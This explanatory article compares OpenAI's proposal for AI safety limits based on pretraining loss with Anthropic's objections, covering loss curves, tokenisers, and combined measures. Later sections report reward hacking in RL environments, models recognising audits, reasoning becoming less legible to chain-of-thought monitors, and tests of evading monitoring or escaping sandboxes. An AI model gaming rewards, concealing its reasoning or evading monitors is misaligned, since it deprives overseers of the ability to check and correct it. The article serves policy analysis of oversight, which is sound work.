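Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303, and they average 1.03. The third token contributes about three quarters of the total. Perplexity is e raised to this average, here 2.81, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.81 equally likely tokens at each step.

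GPT-4 has a log-perplexity of about 0.91, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.48. OpenAI's latest models are at about 0.76, which corresponds to 2.14. The geometric average of the probability given to the right token rises from 40% to 47%. This seemingly small improvement compounds, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the better model gives the actual text a probability e^15, or about 3.3 million, times higher.

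Pachocki calls pretraining the training of a "compressor", because a program can use a model's predictions to store text in less space. The number of bits needed per token is the loss divided by ln 2, which is 1.31 bits at a loss of 0.91 and 1.10 bits at 0.76. The stored file would be about a sixth smaller with the lower-loss model than with the other.

### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

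OpenAI measured 13 of its models on the same sample of its internal code, which it had kept out of training. Pachocki's post, published by OpenAI, links levels of loss to abilities that appeared around those levels.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Abilities at about this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
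| 0.761 | 2.14 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics, which began below 0.8 |
| 0.732 | 2.08 | Unreleased model, November 2026 | None listed |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | None yet | New ones that Pachocki expects but cannot name |

Mathematics is Pachocki's main example of a sudden change. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before a model at about 0.76 began to solve them one after another. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he thinks AI research could change as abruptly, with a rapid series of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

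The blogger thezvi accepts this account of the mathematics but doubts that it shows how much the loss itself mattered. Nearly everything about leading models improves over time, so a new ability will coincide with a lower loss whether or not the lower loss caused it. The table also matches abilities to levels only after the fact.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and on a concrete goal to meet before passing it. Pachocki's example of such a goal is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. He also wants shared rules for testing models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range before anyone uses them, partly because he expects current auditing methods to work less well as loss falls.

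He set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. There may not be much time to choose a limit. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss 0.032 above the top of the range he is worried about, and if OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the pace it has since February, it will reach that range in about two and a half months.

### Advantages over operation counts and tests

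If a developer uses a better training method with the same amount of compute, its model's pretraining loss falls, so a limit on loss would reflect improvements that a compute count misses. Regulators would not need the expensive experiments that convert raw compute into effective compute, and the limit would apply equally whether people or AI systems found the better method.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan agrees and writes that algorithmic progress has made total training compute a much worse guide to a model's ability than pretraining loss. Anthropic's own models support this claim, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

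Loss also remains informative when benchmark scores stop improving. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely saturated the benchmarks for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whereas a model can keep getting better at predicting the same text until it reaches the limit of what is predictable. A developer can also measure loss during pretraining and stop at that point, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to act on its abilities. Regulators would get the loss figure later than a compute estimate but well before a capability score.

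Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* gives almost in full. Companies use different test data and train on different mixtures, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Gains made after pretraining, above all from step-by-step reasoning, do not lower it. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

That last weakness affects where limits should go. Even an ideal reader could not predict a text perfectly, and the term E in the scaling formula of Hoffmann's team represents this floor on the loss. Suppose the floor is 0.60 for OpenAI's code. GPT-4 would be 0.31 above it and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.16 above it, so a fall of 0.15 roughly halved the distance. The next halving would take a fall of only 0.08. Pachocki expects that, near the floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger leaps in intelligence.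 If he is right, evenly spaced limits would permit larger and larger leaps.

### The bend in early 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's released models, leaving out the unreleased one. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, where the lines meet, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The estimate is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives a range of roughly 4 to 10 times. Even a fourfold speedup is a sharp change, and the capability indices show no matching change.

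Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the curve as rare evidence from a closed company that pretraining still yields gains. There had been reason to doubt this, as GPT-5.2 was hardly better at predicting OpenAI's code than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. thezvi, who points this out, concludes that apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

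Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the capability index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, and that METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. OpenAI's loss was almost flat then. Loss began improving faster almost two years after the index did, without a matching change in the index. A regulator who had fitted a formula in 2023 to convert loss into ability would have underestimated progress in the first case and overestimated it in the second.

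Several things could explain the missing response in 2026. METR suggests that scores depend on how well a model uses extra tokens as well as on how well it predicts text. It may also take time for reinforcement learning to draw out what a better pretrained model can do, and nine months is not long for a change of pace to show up in a noisy index. The tests could also be at fault, since Kinniment and colleagues found that AI abilities were getting harder to measure over this period.

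thezvi reports that Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who argued that inference undermines compute thresholds, is concerned that the bend could be partly an artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out code is small.

OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the same one, but GPT-4o used a newer one with a larger vocabulary, which generally means fewer, longer tokens that are each harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for the switch, the figures understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the 2022–2025 line should be steeper. That would reduce the sevenfold ratio, but it would not explain a fall that began in 2026.

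The choice of text could matter more. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki concedes that a test on code gives little idea of how capable early models like GPT-2 were overall. The relationship between a model's loss on one kind of text and its loss on another depends largely on its training data. A company that added much more code to that data would see loss fall faster on code than on legal documents or novels. Plotting loss on a second kind of text would show how much of the bend in the curve is general. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to AI automating the work.

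### One company's loss and another's

Microsoft has supplied the only direct comparison between companies. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set and got a log-perplexity of 0.819. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says this is in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a statement that thezvi quotes, he explains that the figures are comparable because Microsoft also uses OpenAI's tokeniser. He expects other companies to need a different unit, bits per byte.

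Loss per token depends partly on the tokeniser. For example, one company's tokeniser might split a 400-byte passage into 100 tokens and another's into 130. If both models give the passage the same probability, with a total negative logarithm of 80 nats, the first company reports a loss of 0.80 per token and the second 0.62, although neither model predicts better. Converting the total to bits and dividing by the length in bytes gives 0.29 bits per byte for both.

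Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to object to a per-token version of the proposal. Measuring loss in bits per byte would remove that distortion, but companies would still have to agree on a test text. OpenAI's private code is an awkward choice, because rivals need OpenAI's permission to use it and outsiders cannot inspect it.

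### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units, and its figures start at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that only the shape of its curve, not the height, can be compared with OpenAI's.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's pretraining losses followed similar paths overall. Loss fell by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, and by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, over roughly the same years. Anthropic's path was smoother. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025, and by about 0.043 a year between April and November 2026, counting unreleased models. Its rate of decline therefore increased about 2.4-fold, compared with sevenfold for OpenAI.

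It is also fairly close to the 1.9-fold acceleration METR found in Anthropic's capability scores since October 2025, so the two measures may have sped up together at Anthropic. The periods don't match exactly, and each slope is based on a handful of points.

A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, offers another explanation of the capability scores. nostalgebraist observes that the slope of each company's trend on the public Epoch index roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. If so, a limit on pretraining loss would not have restricted the main cause of either speedup. The steeper fall in Anthropic's loss suggests better pretraining contributed to its speedup, but does not show how much.

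### Ability that loss does not register

Kaplan's main objection is that reinforcement learning can greatly raise a model's ability without changing its pretraining loss. Anthropic has scored both companies' models on the AECI, its internal version of the Epoch index, and 机器之心 gives many of the matched figures. The two companies' pretraining losses are on different scales.

| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
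|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
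| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 10.5 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two have the same loss. Training compute is misleading about GPT-4.5 in the same way, since GPT-4.5 probably took more operations to train than GPT-5, which is stronger.

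Pachocki could reply that pretraining loss measures a model's potential, since in his account pretraining creates abilities and later techniques draw them out. On that view, GPT-4.5 had more potential than o3 and might have become the stronger model with o3's reinforcement learning. A limit that forbade GPT-4.5 before o3 would then have been right.

However, the reply implies a problem for any fixed limit. If o3's ability was already latent in a model with GPT-4o's loss, then the ability of models with a given loss rises as post-training improves. OpenAI's models became far more useful from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 while their loss stayed near 0.90. A limit based on what models with that loss can do today would let through much stronger models later, as a fixed compute threshold does.

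Loss and ability agree much better among the seven most recent Claude models in the table. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher AECI score. The exception is the pair of the unreleased August model and Opus 5.5, in which the August model has the lower loss but scores slightly lower. All seven presumably had extensive reinforcement learning, so differences in their scores reflect differences in pretraining more clearly. Some of the agreement arises because newer models tend to have both lower loss and better post-training.

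The comparison between the two companies' scores is less exact, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the publicly available ones, which probably understates OpenAI's scores. This does not affect the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3.

### Making the number look worse

Developers normally want a low pretraining loss, but a limit would give them a reason to report a high one. Kaplan argues that doing so would have almost no downside for them. Customers pay for the finished model and never see its pretraining loss. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

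机器之心 lists several of Kaplan's examples of how a developer could raise its reported loss. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters late in pretraining, which lowers the loss. A developer could change that schedule, report the higher loss, and recover the difference in post-training. It could add a second training objective alongside next-token prediction, or switch to text diffusion, in which a model learns to reconstruct damaged text instead of predicting the next token. It could also leave the test text in a format unlike its training data. Kaplan thinks none of these changes would necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning, and that companies could end up making them without meaning to cheat.

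He considers a capability index harder to understate, because a company would have to make its product worse or lie, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie. Heim and Koessler trusted tests less, warning in 2024 that developers can easily lower a test score on purpose. Reasoning models have strengthened their point, because a company can run the tests with a small token budget, report a modest score, and sell the same model with a larger budget.

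Inspection would help with both measures, because an auditor who could see the training settings would notice an unusual schedule or a mismatched test format. Text diffusion is a harder problem, because a model trained that way may have no next-token loss comparable to its competitors'.

### Pushing developers towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper pretrained models. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage, where the limit would not count it. He thinks the resulting models could be more dangerous than the ones the limit prevented.

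His reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model to do whatever the scoring program rewards. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and if one has a badly designed reward, heavy training can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to such faulty environments. Pretraining has a simpler objective, and in Anthropic's experience a stronger pretrained model generalises better from training meant to make it behave well.

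The evidence comes from automated audits of four Claude models that went through the same round of post-training. IT之家 reports misalignment scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Among these four, models with larger pretrained models scored better.

The result rests on only four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for evaluation awareness, meaning it was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. This fits Pachocki's prediction that models become more aware of tests, and audits less reliable, as loss falls. The result could therefore mean that stronger pretrained models behave better, or that they are better at noticing an audit.

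Pachocki worries that a strongly pretrained model may do more of its reasoning internally, where a chain-of-thought monitor cannot read it. Kaplan accepts much of this. OpenAI found that its models can do a wider range of tasks without written reasoning as loss falls, and reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat less legible. Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier Claude models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that monitoring models can grow stronger along with the models they watch, and can still look for specific acts such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation.

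Each company has evidence for the danger it emphasises, but neither has compared the two dangers directly. A fair test would compare misbehaviour in two equally capable models, one with strong pretraining and light reinforcement learning, the other with weak pretraining and heavy reinforcement learning. Kaplan's objection is strongest against a limit on loss alone. Pachocki's proposal was broader, since he wrote of perplexity and other measurements, but he did not say which other measurements or how much they should count.

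### Kaplan's combination of measures

Before Kaplan's article, thezvi had complained that Anthropic said it preferred capability tests without naming a concrete alternative to perplexity. Kaplan now proposes keeping pretraining loss as an early warning and combining it with measures taken after training:

- a general capability score such as the Epoch index
- internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
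- the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research, and how much of that research people still oversee

The last of these addresses the outcome both companies say they want to avoid, in which AI systems improve their successors without human control. It does not depend on how a model became capable, but it is the hardest to measure, as METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic showed. A capability score covers the gains from reinforcement learning that pretraining loss misses, but Anthropic's score is private, and the public index is an average, which can hide a dangerous skill.

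Measures can also conflict. Loss and the AECI rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders, so an agreement would have to specify whether crossing one limit is enough to stop a developer. Requiring developers to stop at whichever limit they reach first would keep them from getting around the loss limit through heavy reinforcement learning, and would give them less reason to manipulate the loss. It would also stop some models that are not especially capable, such as GPT-4.5.

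Kaplan relies on two mechanisms to make the measures effective. One is embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, whom both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host. The other is a pause of some days between when a company finishes training a new frontier model and when it starts using the model for research on AI capabilities, so that evaluators have time to test it.

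Both are aimed at unreleased models. Anthropic's unreleased November model scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2 on the AECI, a larger gain than from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. It is the strongest model Anthropic already uses internally, and tests that began at public release would come too late to affect that use.
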